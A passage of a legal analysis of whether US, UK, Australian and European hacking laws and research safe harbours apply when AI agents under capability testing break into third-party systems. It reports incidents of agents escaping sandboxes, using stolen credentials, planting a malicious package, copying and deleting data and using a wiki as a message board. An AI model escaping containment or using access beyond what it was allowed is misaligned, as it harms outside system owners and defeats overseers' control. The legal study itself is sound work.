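Ohm's substitution also leads to different results for different incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. An employee who honestly believed that could argue that the unauthorised access was a mistake. An employee who stopped after concluding that the target was real, as an internal Anthropic model did, would be in a better position still. But a prosecutor would have to rely on what a model wrote to prove what it "believed", and Anthropic now says that it relied too heavily on such evidence itself.

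If the software's intent does not count, the prosecution has to find intent among the staff. At OpenAI, different people had each seen some of the warning signs. Some American courts allow a jury to combine what different employees knew. In United States v. Bank of New England (1987), an appeals court approved a jury instruction that the bank knew everything its employees collectively knew. Other judges distrust this idea of collective knowledge. In United States v. Science Applications International Corporation (2010), a civil fraud case, an appeals court rejected it as a way of proving a company's guilty state of mind when no individual had one.

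Collective knowledge, which pools what OpenAI's staff knew, might help a prosecutor show that the company knew its agents could get out. It would not show that anyone intended the agents to enter Hugging Face, because combining what several people knew does not create a purpose that none of them had.

### The dispute over charges

Federal policy makes a prosecution harder still. Under the Department of Justice's manual, prosecutors will charge access without authorisation only if the defendant knew at the time the facts that made the access unauthorised. They can prove that knowledge from security measures the defendant encountered, messages that clearly refused permission, or the defendant's own statements and behaviour. The agents encountered plenty of security measures at Hugging Face, but the policy concerns what the defendant knew, and OpenAI says it did not learn where its agents had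 been until a week after they had finished. Even if the department withdrew the policy, the statute would still require intentional access.

Leonard Bailey, who once led the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer-crime section, therefore told Johnson that he would not look to a CFAA charge for these incidents under the current statute. He also doubted that an amendment would help much, since Congress tries to keep such laws neutral between technologies. Bailey helped write the department's policy of declining to prosecute good-faith security research.

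Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon, thinks only the first company could say that it did not know its models might do this. After a second, third or fourth incident, in his view, a developer at least knows that they might. Mishcon de Reya, a British law firm, likewise expected in *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) that the next organisation would find it harder to plead ignorance.

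Kajunju is right that ignorance has become less believable, but his argument supports a finding of recklessness more than one of intent. A developer that has read the 2026 reports knows that a model with internet access may attack a stranger. That does not show that the developer knows an attack will happen in a given run, still less that it wants one. In AISI's July test, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. A risk of that size is a strong reason for better controls, but it is far below the near-certainty that lawyers usually require before they treat foreseeing a result as knowing it. Kajunju's argument would be stronger if a developer repeated an almost identical set-up that had already failed several times.

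The same distinction applies to an Above the Law article, published in the week of OpenAI's announcement, which argued that the test lacked the marks of criminal recklessness. The article compared switching off safeguards to removing the brakes for a crash test and noted that OpenAI had tried to contain its models. The warning signs that OpenAI disclosed in August make recklessness much easier to argue, but recklessness alone does not prove the access element.

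Prosecutors face some political pressure to bring cases. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, tells the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The order does not widen the offences, as Alston & Bird point out. It is a much better fit for a criminal who sends an agent to steal data than for a tester whose agent escapes. Hugging Face contacted law enforcement when it detected the intrusion, according to Above the Law. At the end of July, Alston & Bird knew of no case on criminal liability under the CFAA for autonomous hacking by AI agents.

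### The United Kingdom and Australia

British law leaves much the same gap. Section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform a function with intent to secure access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The intent need not be aimed at any particular computer, so a hacker can be guilty even if he did not care whose machine he entered. A tester who thinks that every target is a simulation has a stronger argument, because he does not know that any access is unauthorised. Mishcon de Reya concluded that OpenAI did not appear to have had the necessary intent, and that Parliament may need to consider an offence of negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause serious harm.

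The firm did not discuss sections 3 and 3ZA, which mention recklessness. Section 3 covers unauthorised acts by a person who intends to impair a computer or is reckless about whether the acts will impair it. It carries up to ten years in prison. Section 3ZA covers acts that cause, or create a significant risk of, serious damage to human welfare, the environment, the economy or national security. Its maximum sentence is life imprisonment in the gravest cases. Both sections require the person to know that the act is unauthorised. As in (a)(5)(B), recklessness applies only to the consequences.

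Under section 3, a person who causes an act counts as having done it, so a court could treat starting an agent as the beginning of whatever the agent does. That would help a prosecutor connect the tester to the intrusion without treating the software as an employee, but the tester would still lack the knowledge the offence requires. Companies are also harder to convict in Britain than in the United States, because English law has traditionally required fault in someone senior enough to count as the company's directing mind.

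Australia's Criminal Code resembles the other two laws in what a person must intend and know, but it defines causing unauthorised access more broadly. Its basic hacking offence, section 478.1, requires a person to intend access to data behind an access control and to know that the access is unauthorised. Under section 477.2, on modifying data, recklessness about the resulting impairment is enough, but the person must still know that the modification is unauthorised. Under section 476.2, a person causes unauthorised access if their conduct "substantially contributes" to it, and staff who launch an agent with the tools to attack may well meet that test.

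The larger difference is section 12.3, which lets prosecutors attribute intention, knowledge or recklessness to a company that expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted an offence. They can prove this by showing that its corporate culture directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to the breach, or that the company failed to create and maintain a culture that required compliance. Corporate culture includes attitudes, policies, rules and practices, either across the company or in the part involved. A prosecutor could therefore build a case from ignored alerts, hurried restarts and a habit of treating escapes as a technical nuisance, without identifying any manager who intended the break-in.

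This matters for the incident involving Australia's Medicare portal, in which an OpenAI agent reportedly read non-public files and wrote to an internal server. A prosecution would still be difficult, because the culture must have led to the hacking offence itself, and lax safety in general might not be enough. An employee, agent or officer must also have carried out the physical part of the offence, and it is unclear whether launching the run counts. Prosecutors have rarely used the culture provisions, so there is little guidance on how a court would apply them. Even so, Australia's law is the only one of the three with an established way to attribute criminal intent to an organisation based on its habits.

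### The offences applied to the test cases

In case A, the developer runs a closed test on its own machines, so no access is unauthorised, even if the model takes over an internal server, as OpenAI's agents did.

Case B, the search for unknown flaws in other people's software, is also outside the CFAA's access offences as long as the software runs on the tester's own computers. The offences protect computers and the information in them, so a software licence that forbids reverse engineering does not make this testing an access offence. If the product runs only on its maker's servers, the tester needs the maker's permission to attack them.

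When the owner consents, as in case C, the outcome depends on what the consent covers. If a client lets a tester attack its network but puts the payroll database off limits, an engineer who deliberately sends an agent into that database may commit the (a)(2) offence by exceeding authorised access. The (a)(5)(B) and (a)(5)(C) offences do not cover someone who only exceeds permission, because both require access "without authorization". If the agent stays within the agreed area and accidentally crashes a server, none of the four offences applies, and the dispute is about the contract. Testing machines that belong to the client's suppliers or customers requires those owners' consent, but a tester who reasonably relied on the client's assurance about those machines would lack the knowledge that federal prosecutors look for.

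Case D is a test that reaches a stranger's system. In the Hugging Face incident, most elements of (a)(2) are easy to prove. Hugging Face's servers are protected computers. The agents entered them using stolen credentials and software flaws, so they had no authorisation. They obtained information, including four private code repositories. Damage under (a)(5) needs more evidence, because a prosecutor would have to show that running commands on 41 workers impaired the machines or their data. According to Above the Law, the company said it had to rebuild compromised machines, which suggests impairment.

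The case then fails because the public evidence does not show intentional access. OpenAI's staff intentionally ran a hacking test, but against targets the company had chosen and in an environment meant to have no internet access. Under (a)(5)(A), a prosecutor would not have to prove access but would have to prove intent to cause damage, which is even harder. Charging an attempt would not avoid this problem, since a person who attempts a crime must mean to commit it.

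The tests at Irregular raise a different problem because the tester told a model to attack a named target, and the name turned out to match a real company's. In one sense the tester intended access to whatever computer the name led to. But the tester believed the target was fictional. If, as Jones held, "intentionally" covers the lack of permission as well as the entry, an honest mistake about who owns the machine is a defence, even if a careful tester would have checked the name first.

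AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, so it cannot claim that it never expected them to reach outside computers. But reaching a public website is lawful, and nobody has suggested that AISI wanted its agents to go further. The CFAA's exemption for official investigative, protective and intelligence work covers only US agencies, so it would not protect AISI.

Trajectory Labs' experiment comes closest to a hacking offence. The company pointed its agents at Epoch AI's real website, asked for answers that did not exist and told them never to stop. A prosecutor could argue that this amounted to ordering a break-in. The researchers could reply that they had asked for information, not an intrusion, and that they later moved the experiment to a local copy. It is also unclear whether the agents ever accessed anything protected. In the Texas case, a university official compared scanning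 for weaknesses to "rattling doorknobs", and state courts that Jones cited had held that failed password guesses are not yet access.

Staff's actions after they notice an intrusion could matter more than how the test began. If an engineer sees that an agent is inside a stranger's system and tells it to carry on, the engineer knows the access is unauthorised and intends it to continue. That would satisfy even the Justice Department's policy, and the company could be liable through its employee in the ordinary way. The case is harder if the engineer sees the intrusion but fails to stop it, because the CFAA punishes accessing a computer and does not expressly require anyone to end access that a machine has begun.

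## The US good-faith research policy applied to developers

Federal prosecutors have instructions not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research, but these instructions give AI developers little protection. A developer running a closed test on its own machines does not need them. Searching for flaws in someone else's live service may qualify if the developer reports what it finds, but a test that strays into a third party's system almost certainly does not.

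### What counts as good-faith research

The Department of Justice announced the policy in May 2022, replacing one from 2014. The new policy was the first to direct prosecutors not to charge good-faith research. The department added that claiming to do research is "not a free pass" and gave the example of someone who looks for flaws to extort the owner.

The operative text is in the Justice Manual, the handbook for federal prosecutors. Its definition comes from a 2021 recommendation by the Register of Copyrights, who was advising on exemptions from the ban on breaking digital locks. The definition sets conditions on purpose, manner and use:

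- The person must access a computer "solely" to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith.
- The person must work in a manner "designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public".
- The person must use the results "primarily" to improve security or safety for the whole "class" of device, machine or online service concerned, or for its users.

The word "solely" makes the purpose condition the strictest. Taken literally, it would exclude most professional researchers, who also want a fee, a bounty or a reputation. Under a more sensible reading, the condition covers only the person's purpose in entering the computer, not their reasons for doing such work. Developers need that reading too, because their tests are always also meant to produce a score that helps them decide how to release a model.

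Prosecutors should decline a case if the available evidence shows that the defendant's conduct was good-faith research and that the defendant intended it to be. A developer would therefore be wise to record, before a test, which flaws it is looking for and whom it will tell about them, because an explanation written after an incident would be weaker evidence.

The policy still appears to be in force. The Department of Justice's manual contained the 2022 text in May 2026, and Johnson quoted it as current in October. But the department has since begun to write new rules. On October 13 it created a task force on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for advanced AI, whose duties include guidance on prosecuting unlawful conduct that involves AI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. In December the department (2026) issued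 guidance on how prosecutors should judge the compliance programmes of companies that develop or use AI. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, reports that the department repeatedly denied creating a new legal regime, which suggests that the 2022 policy stands for now.

### Tests with the owner's permission

In case A the developer attacks its own computers with its own permission, so prosecutors have no hacking charge to decline.

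In case C the owner's consent has the same effect, as long as the test stays within it. The policy becomes relevant when a tester goes further than the client agreed. Prosecutors will charge someone with exceeding authorised access only if code or configuration divides the computer into areas, such as separate databases or user accounts, and the person entered an area they had no right to enter under any circumstances. A contract can impose such a total ban, but it cannot make permitted access a federal crime by attaching conditions to it.

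The policy therefore still allows a charge against an engineer who knowingly sends an agent into a database that the client has put entirely off limits. If the client allows access only at night and the engineer runs the agent at noon, the policy rules out a charge, and the client would have to rely on contract law. This distinction helps people who test AI agents. Nobody can list an agent's possible actions in advance, so a careful client will probably set many conditions on speed, hours and methods, and breaking one of them would not lead to federal prosecution.

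### Searching live services for unknown flaws

Case B, the search for unknown flaws in other people's software, also falls outside the CFAA's access offences as long as the software runs on the tester's own computers. The policy matters when the product is an online service running on its maker's servers. A developer that lets a model attack such a service without the maker's permission is in the same legal position as an independent researcher who does so, and the policy was written for such researchers.

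The developer can fairly argue that its purpose qualifies under the policy. The model's task is to find flaws in the service, so the developer accesses the service to test it for flaws, even if it also wants to score the model. The argument is weaker if the model has to do more than the search requires. Running a harmless command or reading a planted file is usually enough to show that a flaw is real. A test that requires the model to copy customer records to score a point goes beyond investigating the flaw.

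The condition on manner concerns how the developer designs the test, so a carefully designed test can still meet it even if an accident happens. On a live service, a careful design might include test accounts, a limit on how fast the model sends requests and a person who approves each attack before the model runs it. Switching off the model's safeguards does not by itself break the condition, but the developer then needs other controls to replace them.

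Meeting the condition on use depends mainly on reporting. OpenAI reported the flaws Astra found to the software's maintainers, which the policy aims to encourage. The June 2026 executive order on AI may make reporting easier. It directs the Treasury to set up a voluntary clearinghouse to coordinate the discovery of flaws and the distribution of patches, according to National Law Review's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026).

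Testers also have a reason to keep flaws secret. Once a flaw is published, it can enter a model's training data and no longer work as a fair test question. OpenAI suspects this happened with Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. A developer that withholds an unfixed flaw for this reason fails the condition, because it is using the information primarily for measurement. A developer that reports the flaw at once and reuses it after the maker has fixed it should pass, because "primarily" allows a secondary use. Training a later model on the successful attack is harder to classify, because the developer may have reported the flaw promptly and still get most of the lasting value from a model that is better at attacking.

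### A test that reaches a stranger's system

Case D first fails the policy's purpose requirement. When OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could solve ExploitGym tasks, and nobody was testing Hugging Face for flaws. The agents did find flaws in those systems, but used them to get in. The same is true of the tests at Irregular.

The developers have a stronger argument about the manner of their testing. OpenAI had tried to keep its agents offline, and Anthropic believed that its models had no internet access, both of which are precautions against harm to outsiders. But OpenAI restarted its tests three days after discovering that its package server had been compromised, and Anthropic has admitted relying largely on one layer of protection. Once the models were online, little in either company's test design limited what they could do to outsiders.

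The condition on manner also does not mention companies. It covers harm to "individuals or the public", so a lawyer could argue that breaking into a company's servers harms neither. When IBM (2025) adapted the definition for researchers who test its own systems, it closed this gap by adding IBM to those the research must not harm. The argument would help a developer little in the worst of the 2026 incidents, because they also affected individuals. OpenAI's agents used the login details of Hugging Face's users, and Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk.

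To qualify under the policy, a developer in case D would also have to contradict its best answer to a CFAA charge, which is that it never intended its model to enter the stranger's system. It would have to show that it intended to do good-faith research on a computer it had accessed. If the entry was an accident, the charge fails and the developer doesn't need the policy. If a prosecutor can prove that the entry was deliberate, the developer has to explain why it chose that target, and wanting to measure its own model is a poor explanation.

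Trajectory Labs did choose a target, Epoch AI's website, so it could not as easily argue that the access was accidental. But its experiment studied how agents behave when a task is impossible. Even if the agents had found a serious flaw in the site and the researchers had reported it the same day, the purpose of the access would not have been to test the site's security.

### Measurement as a form of defence

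Developers could reply that measuring a model's hacking ability is itself security research. Tests on Astra led OpenAI to delay parts of its release and restrict its most advanced abilities, which protects everyone whose computers the model could have attacked. Under the policy, the research can benefit the class of computers to which the accessed one belongs, or the users of that class, even if it doesn't benefit the accessed computer itself. What a model can do to one web server matters to everyone who runs one. If the law doesn't treat these tests as research, developers may run fewer of them and learn about dangerous abilities later.

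The Department of Justice has drawn a similar parallel. Nicole Argentieri, then head of its Criminal Division, said in a 2024 speech (*Principal Deputy Assistant Attorney General Nicole M. Argentieri Delivers Remarks*) that independent research on AI systems would help protect them, much as security research protects computers. She promised a revised framework for reporting flaws in AI systems and said the department would consult researchers about the criminal law.

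The argument is reasonably strong on use, but only if "class" is read very broadly. If the class is every computer connected to the internet, the word hardly limits anything, since nearly all knowledge about hacking helps somebody online. On a narrower reading, Hugging Face belongs to the class of online platforms that host AI models and data, and the operators of those platforms learn little about their own security from a model's score on flaws in browsers and the Linux kernel.

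The policy's purpose requirement weakens the argument that it covers developers' tests. The policy protects access to a computer for the purpose of testing a security flaw, and a model's ability to hack is not a flaw in the computer it breaks into. A developer could describe a dangerous ability as a flaw in the model. But the model runs on computers that the developer owns or rents, so the developer would have no reason to access anyone else's to test that flaw.

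Argentieri's speech does not fill the gap either. She was mainly encouraging outsiders to examine AI systems and report what they found, and she said much of this research can be lawful when people do it "in good faith and without doing harm". Her support for AI testing therefore had much the same conditions as the policy.

HackerOne, a company that runs programmes in which organisations reward outsiders for reporting flaws, also reads the policy narrowly. Its *Request to Develop a Charging Policy under the CFAA* (2024) asked the department to protect people who test AI systems for harms such as bias and misinformation, because the existing policy covered only research "performed for security purposes". HackerOne (2025) repeated the complaint in comments to the White House science office. Testing a model's hacking ability is much closer to traditional security work than testing for bias is,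 so a developer has a better claim to protection than the researchers HackerOne had in mind. Even so, HackerOne wants the broadest possible protection for AI testing and did not think the current wording provided it.

The argument from defence is a good reason to change the policy or to treat a careful developer leniently. It is much less convincing as a reading of the current text, at least for tests that reach strangers' systems.

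### The limits of a prosecutors' policy

A developer that falls outside the definition will not necessarily face charges. Prosecutors weigh good-faith research alongside other factors, including the sensitivity of the system, the harm to the victim and the need for deterrence. Under the policy, the need for deterrence may be greater if the activity is a new area of crime or involves a novel or sophisticated technique. A break-in by 700 AI agents fits both descriptions. In the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026), Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, said the Justice Department would have to consider whether to make an example of a company whose reckless test caused substantial damage.

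Senior officials have shown less interest in such cases. According to the same article, FBI director Kash Patel told a congressional hearing in September that the bureau needed to pursue people who create rogue models intending to commit a crime. Attorney General Todd Blanche said the department would investigate anyone in AI who broke the criminal law but had no plans to regulate the industry. For now, the CFAA's intent requirement and these priorities protect a developer in case D far more than the research policy does.

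If prosecutors investigated, the December guidance on compliance programmes might matter more than the definition of research. According to Smalley, the department expects companies to have rigorous internal controls, so that their technology works as planned and they find and fix problems quickly. That standard suits an accidental break-in much better than a good-faith test does. It would also be uncomfortable for Anthropic, which took months to discover some of its incidents, and for OpenAI, which saw warning signs in May and June.

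The research policy creates no rights that a defendant can enforce, so if a prosecutor violated it by charging a developer, the developer could not use the violation to have the case dismissed. The safeguards are internal to the Justice Department. Prosecutors must consult its computer-crime section before bringing CFAA charges, and must inform the Deputy Attorney General if they intend to go against the section's written recommendation. These steps would restrain an overeager local prosecutor, but they would not stop the department from changing the policy.

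The policy also covers only CFAA charges. The June 2026 executive order tells the Attorney General to prioritise other offences as well, including wire fraud and fraud involving identification documents and login credentials. Mondaq's *AI Authentication Management* argues that the law on identification fraud is well suited to autonomous attacks that tamper with credentials. OpenAI's agents did use other people's credentials, but that law, like the CFAA, requires a guilty state of mind, so it would raise the same difficulty over intent.

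State prosecutors can ignore the policy and apply their own states' hacking laws. When federal prosecutors decide whether to charge, one factor they consider is whether another jurisdiction would prosecute effectively if they declined, so a federal decision not to charge could lead to a state case.

Private plaintiffs are also free to sue. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, researchers cannot rely on the 2022 revision for protection from civil claims under the CFAA. The law firm WSGR thought the revision might make such claims more likely, because it drew attention to the department's view that research can technically violate the statute. A company suing a developer could use that view.

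### Private safe harbours

A company can give researchers permission to access its computers, which the Department of Justice cannot do. Since the CFAA's access offences depend on a lack of authorisation, clear permission from the owner can remove the basis for both a criminal charge and a lawsuit by the owner. A private safe harbour can therefore protect a researcher better than the federal policy, but only on systems that the company controls.

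In the best-known proposal for AI, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and co-authors asked AI companies to make two voluntary commitments. The first was a legal safe harbour for good-faith research in the public interest, provided that researchers followed established practices for disclosing flaws. The second was a technical safe harbour, under which companies would not close researchers' accounts for such work. Longpre and his co-authors also wanted companies to stop judging good faith at their "sole discretion", which they said Meta and Anthropic did at the time.

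As the account closures show, the proposal was meant to help independent researchers. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) complained that AI companies were discouraging safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who exposed flaws. A developer testing its own model does not need protection from such bans. An outside evaluator such as Irregular usually has a contract with the developer, so it would gain little from that protection.

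In January, HackerOne (2026) announced a framework that turns the idea into a standard text companies can adopt. A company that adopts it treats good-faith AI research as authorised, takes no legal action over it and grants limited exemptions from its terms of service. The company also promises to support researchers if third parties make claims against them. HackerOne's lawyer, Ilona Cohen, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the federal policy did not necessarily apply to all AI research and that, without further guidance from the department, industry had to do some of the work itself.

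That last promise comes closest to the problem in case D. If an independent researcher's test led a company's model to attack a stranger's computers, the company might confirm that it had authorised the research. But the stranger could still sue, and a prosecutor could still bring charges, because the company could not authorise access to those computers. The framework reflects this limit by applying only to AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls.

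Developers' own terms have the same limit. OpenAI invites hackers who act in good faith to report flaws in its systems. According to CyberScoop, it also has a network of outside specialists to test its models, whom it selects by application and gives particular assignments. Anthropic requires outside researchers to have the "sole purpose" of finding a flaw to report, to do no more than needed to prove it exists, and to avoid copying or deleting data. Claude Opus 4.7 copied and deleted data in another company's system. A human researcher who did the same to Anthropic's systems would have lost the protection of its terms.

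A private promise could cover a break-in at another company only if that company made it, and many companies have. HackerOne has a separate safe harbour for research on ordinary software and websites, which it switches on by default for new customers. A model that escapes from a test could therefore reach a company that has already authorised good-faith research on its systems. This would rarely help the developer, because HackerOne defines such research almost exactly as the Department of Justice does. A test that fails the federal conditions for purpose, manner and use would also fail the company's.

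These promises are more useful to a developer planning a case B search. The developer can pick live services whose owners have adopted a safe harbour, attack only the systems each owner has listed, and report the flaws its model finds. An owner might still object that the developer's purpose was to measure its model. HackerOne advises owners not to settle such a dispute alone or withdraw protection after the fact, and advises both sides to look to established good practice if they cannot agree. A developer could avoid the dispute by telling the owner about the test in advance and getting written consent, which would turn case B into case C.

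## Statutory defences for security research outside the United States

Belgium and Portugal protect security researchers by statute, and governments in Germany and the United Kingdom have proposed to do the same. The Belgian law could help a developer that deliberately searches other people's live systems for flaws. None of these laws or proposals fits a test that accidentally reaches someone else's system.

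### Why a statute protects better than a policy

A judge must acquit an accused person who meets the conditions of a statutory defence or exemption, whatever the prosecutor thinks, whereas a prosecutor's policy affects only which cases reach court. Only the legislature can repeal a statutory defence or exemption, and repeal would not normally make people liable for what they did while it was in force.

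British researchers have only informal assurances. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* describes a researcher who told a senior police officer about entering a criminal's network during an investigation. The officer said not to worry because the Crown Prosecution Service would consider the public interest. Researchers and industry groups object that nobody can build a business, buy professional insurance or instruct colleagues on that basis.

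The main argument against a broad defence is that criminals will use it. Mishcon de Reya warn that a bad actor could pose as someone trying to keep systems secure, and the British government reportedly has the same worry. The industry replies that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States have less restrictive rules and have reported no difficulty prosecuting cybercriminals. The comparison is weak evidence for a statutory defence, because the United States has only a prosecutors' policy.

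### Belgium

Belgium legalised well-meant hacking on 15 February 2023, even without the consent of the organisation being tested, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2025*, a guide for lawyers. The current rules are in a law of 26 April 2024, which also implements NIS2, the EU directive on the security of important networks. Mondaq's *Protecting ethical hackers under Belgian law* explains that the protection covers flaws in any digital product or service, including those of organisations that NIS2 does not regulate.

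The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium, the government agency that receives vulnerability reports, says that any natural or legal person may investigate and report flaws in systems located in Belgium, provided they act without fraudulent or malicious intent. A company can therefore claim the law's protection in its own name. DLA Piper (2023) noted that the original version of the law also covered people who tested their own employer's systems.

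In Belgium, researchers may do only what is necessary and proportionate to uncover a flaw, and may not publish it without permission from the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium. Article 23 of the 2024 law also requires them to send the agency and the system's owner a short notice within 24 hours of discovering a potential flaw, and a full one within 72 hours. Researchers may work for profit, but the law excludes those who act fraudulently or maliciously, such as by demanding money from the owner to keep quiet.

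The 2024 law replaced a general exemption with a list of exempt offences, according to Chambers. The list includes hacking, intercepting private communications and breaching professional secrecy, but a researcher who commits an offence not on the list can still face charges for it. The law also gives no protection from prosecution abroad, which matters to a developer running its tests from California.

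### Portugal

Portugal's protection is newer and more detailed. Decree-Law 125/2025 was published on 4 December 2025 and took effect on 3 April 2026, according to Garrigues' *New legal framework for cybersecurity*. The decree-law added Article 8-A to the cybercrime law. ThaiCERT's *Portugal amends cybercrime law, allowing security researchers to legally test systems* (2025) reports that, under this article, unauthorised access and interception may go unpunished if the person acts solely to identify flaws and strengthen security.

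Portugal's decree requires researchers to report what they find immediately, including to the national cybersecurity centre, according to Hackread's *New Portuguese Law Shields Ethical Hackers from Prosecution*. According to Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK '26* (2026), they may not install malware or flood a system with traffic, and they must delete any data they obtained within 10 days after the owner fixes the flaw. The decree also prohibits stealing passwords and deceiving people to get in. Researchers may not seek economic gain beyond their ordinary professional pay, which is a stricter condition than Belgium's.

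### Germany's draft

In November 2024 Germany's justice ministry published a draft that took a simpler approach. Access would not count as unauthorised if the person intended to find a security flaw and report it to the system's operator, the software's maker or the federal cybersecurity office, and if the access was necessary to find the flaw. The draft contained no reporting deadline, no rule on deleting data and no bar on profit.

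Germany's governing coalition collapsed within days, and the draft never reached a vote. The next coalition promised in 2025 to give security researchers legal certainty, but it is unclear whether it had produced a bill by the end of 2026. CyberUp, a campaign to reform Britain's hacking law, already counts Germany among the countries that protect researchers, according to Computer Weekly. But its list also includes the United States, so being listed does not mean that a country has changed its statute.

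### The UK proposal

Britain's security minister, Dan Jarvis, pledged on 3 December 2025 to add a defence to the Computer Misuse Act for people who find and report security flaws, according to Computing's *Government to reform Computer Misuse Act*. The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's planned laws, placed the reform in a National Security Bill. That bill is separate from the National Security (State Threats) Act, which Parliament passed in the summer of 2026. In September the official online copy of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* still contained no defence for researchers.

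Opposition MPs had taken a different approach in February by proposing a clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would have required the government to review the need for a defence (TheyWorkForYou, *New Clause 18*, 2026). The bill was still before Parliament in mid-November, according to Martin's *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (2026).

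People briefed on the government's plan told The Record in May that it would cover only scanning internet-connected systems. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a flaw, so they could not confirm it was real. They would have to do the work in person, be British nationals and hold accreditation from the UK Cyber Security Council. About 300 people, or 0.4% of the country's security workforce, have that accreditation. Jen Ellis, who advises the government on cyber policy, said that tying the defence to credentials would "criminalise the individual, not the act". The Home Office said it was still refining the proposal.

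CyberUp has proposed a much broader defence in text submitted to the UK Parliament. It would protect an accused person who proves that their actions were necessary to detect or prevent crime, or were justified in the public interest. A developer could argue that testing a dangerous model before release is in the public interest, but CyberUp's accompanying principles would also require it to take all reasonable steps to minimise the risks.

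| | Belgium | Portugal | Germany (2024 draft) | UK (plan reported in May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 2023, revised in 2024 | In force since April 2026 | Lapsed; successor unclear | Promised; not in the Act in September 2026 |
| Who qualifies | Any person or company | Whoever does the research | Anyone | Accredited British nationals |
| Purpose | Finding and reporting flaws, without fraud or malice | Solely finding flaws and improving security | Finding a flaw and reporting it | Scanning systems connected to the internet |
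| Limits on method | Necessary and proportionate | No damage, malware, traffic floods, password theft or deception | Necessary to find the flaw | In person; stop once a flaw appears |
| Data | No separate deletion deadline | Delete within 10 days of the fix | No rule | No rule reported |
| Notice | 24 hours, then 72 hours for the full report | Immediately | Intention to report; no deadline | No deadline reported |
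| Commercial gain | Not a bar | Only normal professional pay | Not a bar | No rule reported |

### Whether a company can claim protection

Only the Belgian law expressly covers companies. In Portugal, a company can be criminally liable for hacking by people who act for it, but Article 8-A exempts the act itself from punishment, so the company should also be protected when its staff meet the conditions. German criminal law punishes only individuals, though the authorities can fine a company for an offence by its managers. Under the 2024 draft, qualifying research would not have been an offence, so the authorities could not have fined the company for it.

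The British plan is the least useful to a developer. It would protect accredited individuals who do the testing themselves, and their employer could not rely on it for work done by a model. According to The Record, the plan does not address AI agents.

### Searching live services for flaws

In case B, the search for unknown flaws in other people's software, these protections matter mainly when the model attacks a live service. Belgium is the most favourable of the four for such a search. A developer that also wants a score for its model is not acting fraudulently or maliciously, so this second purpose does not remove the protection. The limit on method is harder to meet, because uncovering a flaw seldom requires the complete attack that a capability test is meant to measure, and the developer would have to justify each further step as necessary. Happe and colleagues argue that the actions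 of AI agents are hard to explain both before and after they happen. A developer that cannot explain why its model took a step will struggle to show that the step was necessary.

The deadlines also cause practical problems. The 24 hours start at the discovery of a potential flaw, and a model working overnight may report dozens, some of them false positives. The developer would need enough staff to sort and report them the next day. It would also need the Belgian agency's permission before including details of an identifiable flaw in the safety document it publishes with the model.

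Portugal requires researchers to act solely to find flaws and improve security, so the developer's second purpose is an obstacle. The developer's engineers earn ordinary salaries, but the company expects the results to help it sell a product, and a court could treat that as a forbidden gain. The German draft required researchers to intend to find and report flaws but did not require this to be their only purpose, so a developer that planned its reports in advance could have qualified.

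### When the model enters a stranger's system

In Case D, a test reaches a stranger's system. A developer whose model escapes in this way meets the Belgian law's condition that there be no fraudulent or malicious intent. But the law protects people who investigate and report flaws, and OpenAI's staff were not investigating Hugging Face.

OpenAI could reply that its agents searched the platform for flaws and that their search counts as the company's own research. As under the US policy, that reply would undermine its best defence to a hacking charge, that it never intended the break-in.

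Portugal's law is slightly more permissive. According to Computer Weekly, it accepts that legitimate work may involve "unanticipated technical overreach". That could help a developer whose model was genuinely looking for flaws in one service and strayed into a connected one. The argument is much weaker for the ExploitGym run, because the agents had no legitimate target on the internet.

Even if a court accepted the purpose, Portugal's conditions rule out methods used in the 2026 incidents, including using other people's credentials, publishing a malicious package and trying to trick a person into running harmful code. The German draft would not have protected OpenAI when its agents used the German site DSEwiki as a message board, because they had no apparent plan to report a flaw to anyone.

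Late discovery makes the duty to notify harder to apply. OpenAI learned of its role in the Hugging Face break-in a week after the break-in ended, and asked the company to cancel the exposed credentials that same day. Under a 24-hour deadline like Belgium's, OpenAI would have been in time if the period began when its staff found out, but a week late if it began when the agents found the flaws. Anthropic would have missed the deadline either way, because it notified the three organisations at least two days after its staff found the incidents.

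The more natural reading is that the deadline runs from when a person finds out, since nobody can report what they do not know. But a developer could then delay its deadline by leaving its transcripts unread, and a court might refuse to allow that. The word "immediately" in the Portuguese law is unclear in the same way. A developer that wants to rely on either law should have someone, or at least a monitoring system, read the model's output during the test.

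### Public evaluators

AISI is a government body, but this gives it little visible legal protection. No public source identifies a statute that authorises its hacking tests. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee in November 2026, notes that AISI is not a regulator, that its work depends on voluntary cooperation and that Britain has no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI.

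AISI probably does not need a statutory defence for a closed test. British government departments can generally do what a private person may lawfully do, and anyone may attack their own machines with a model that its developer has agreed to supply. That freedom does not extend to other people's computers. Intelligence agencies and the police can obtain warrants to interfere with equipment, but AISI is neither. Traditionally, statutes do not bind the Crown unless Parliament says they do. This rule may protect AISI as an institution, but its staff could still face charges as individuals.

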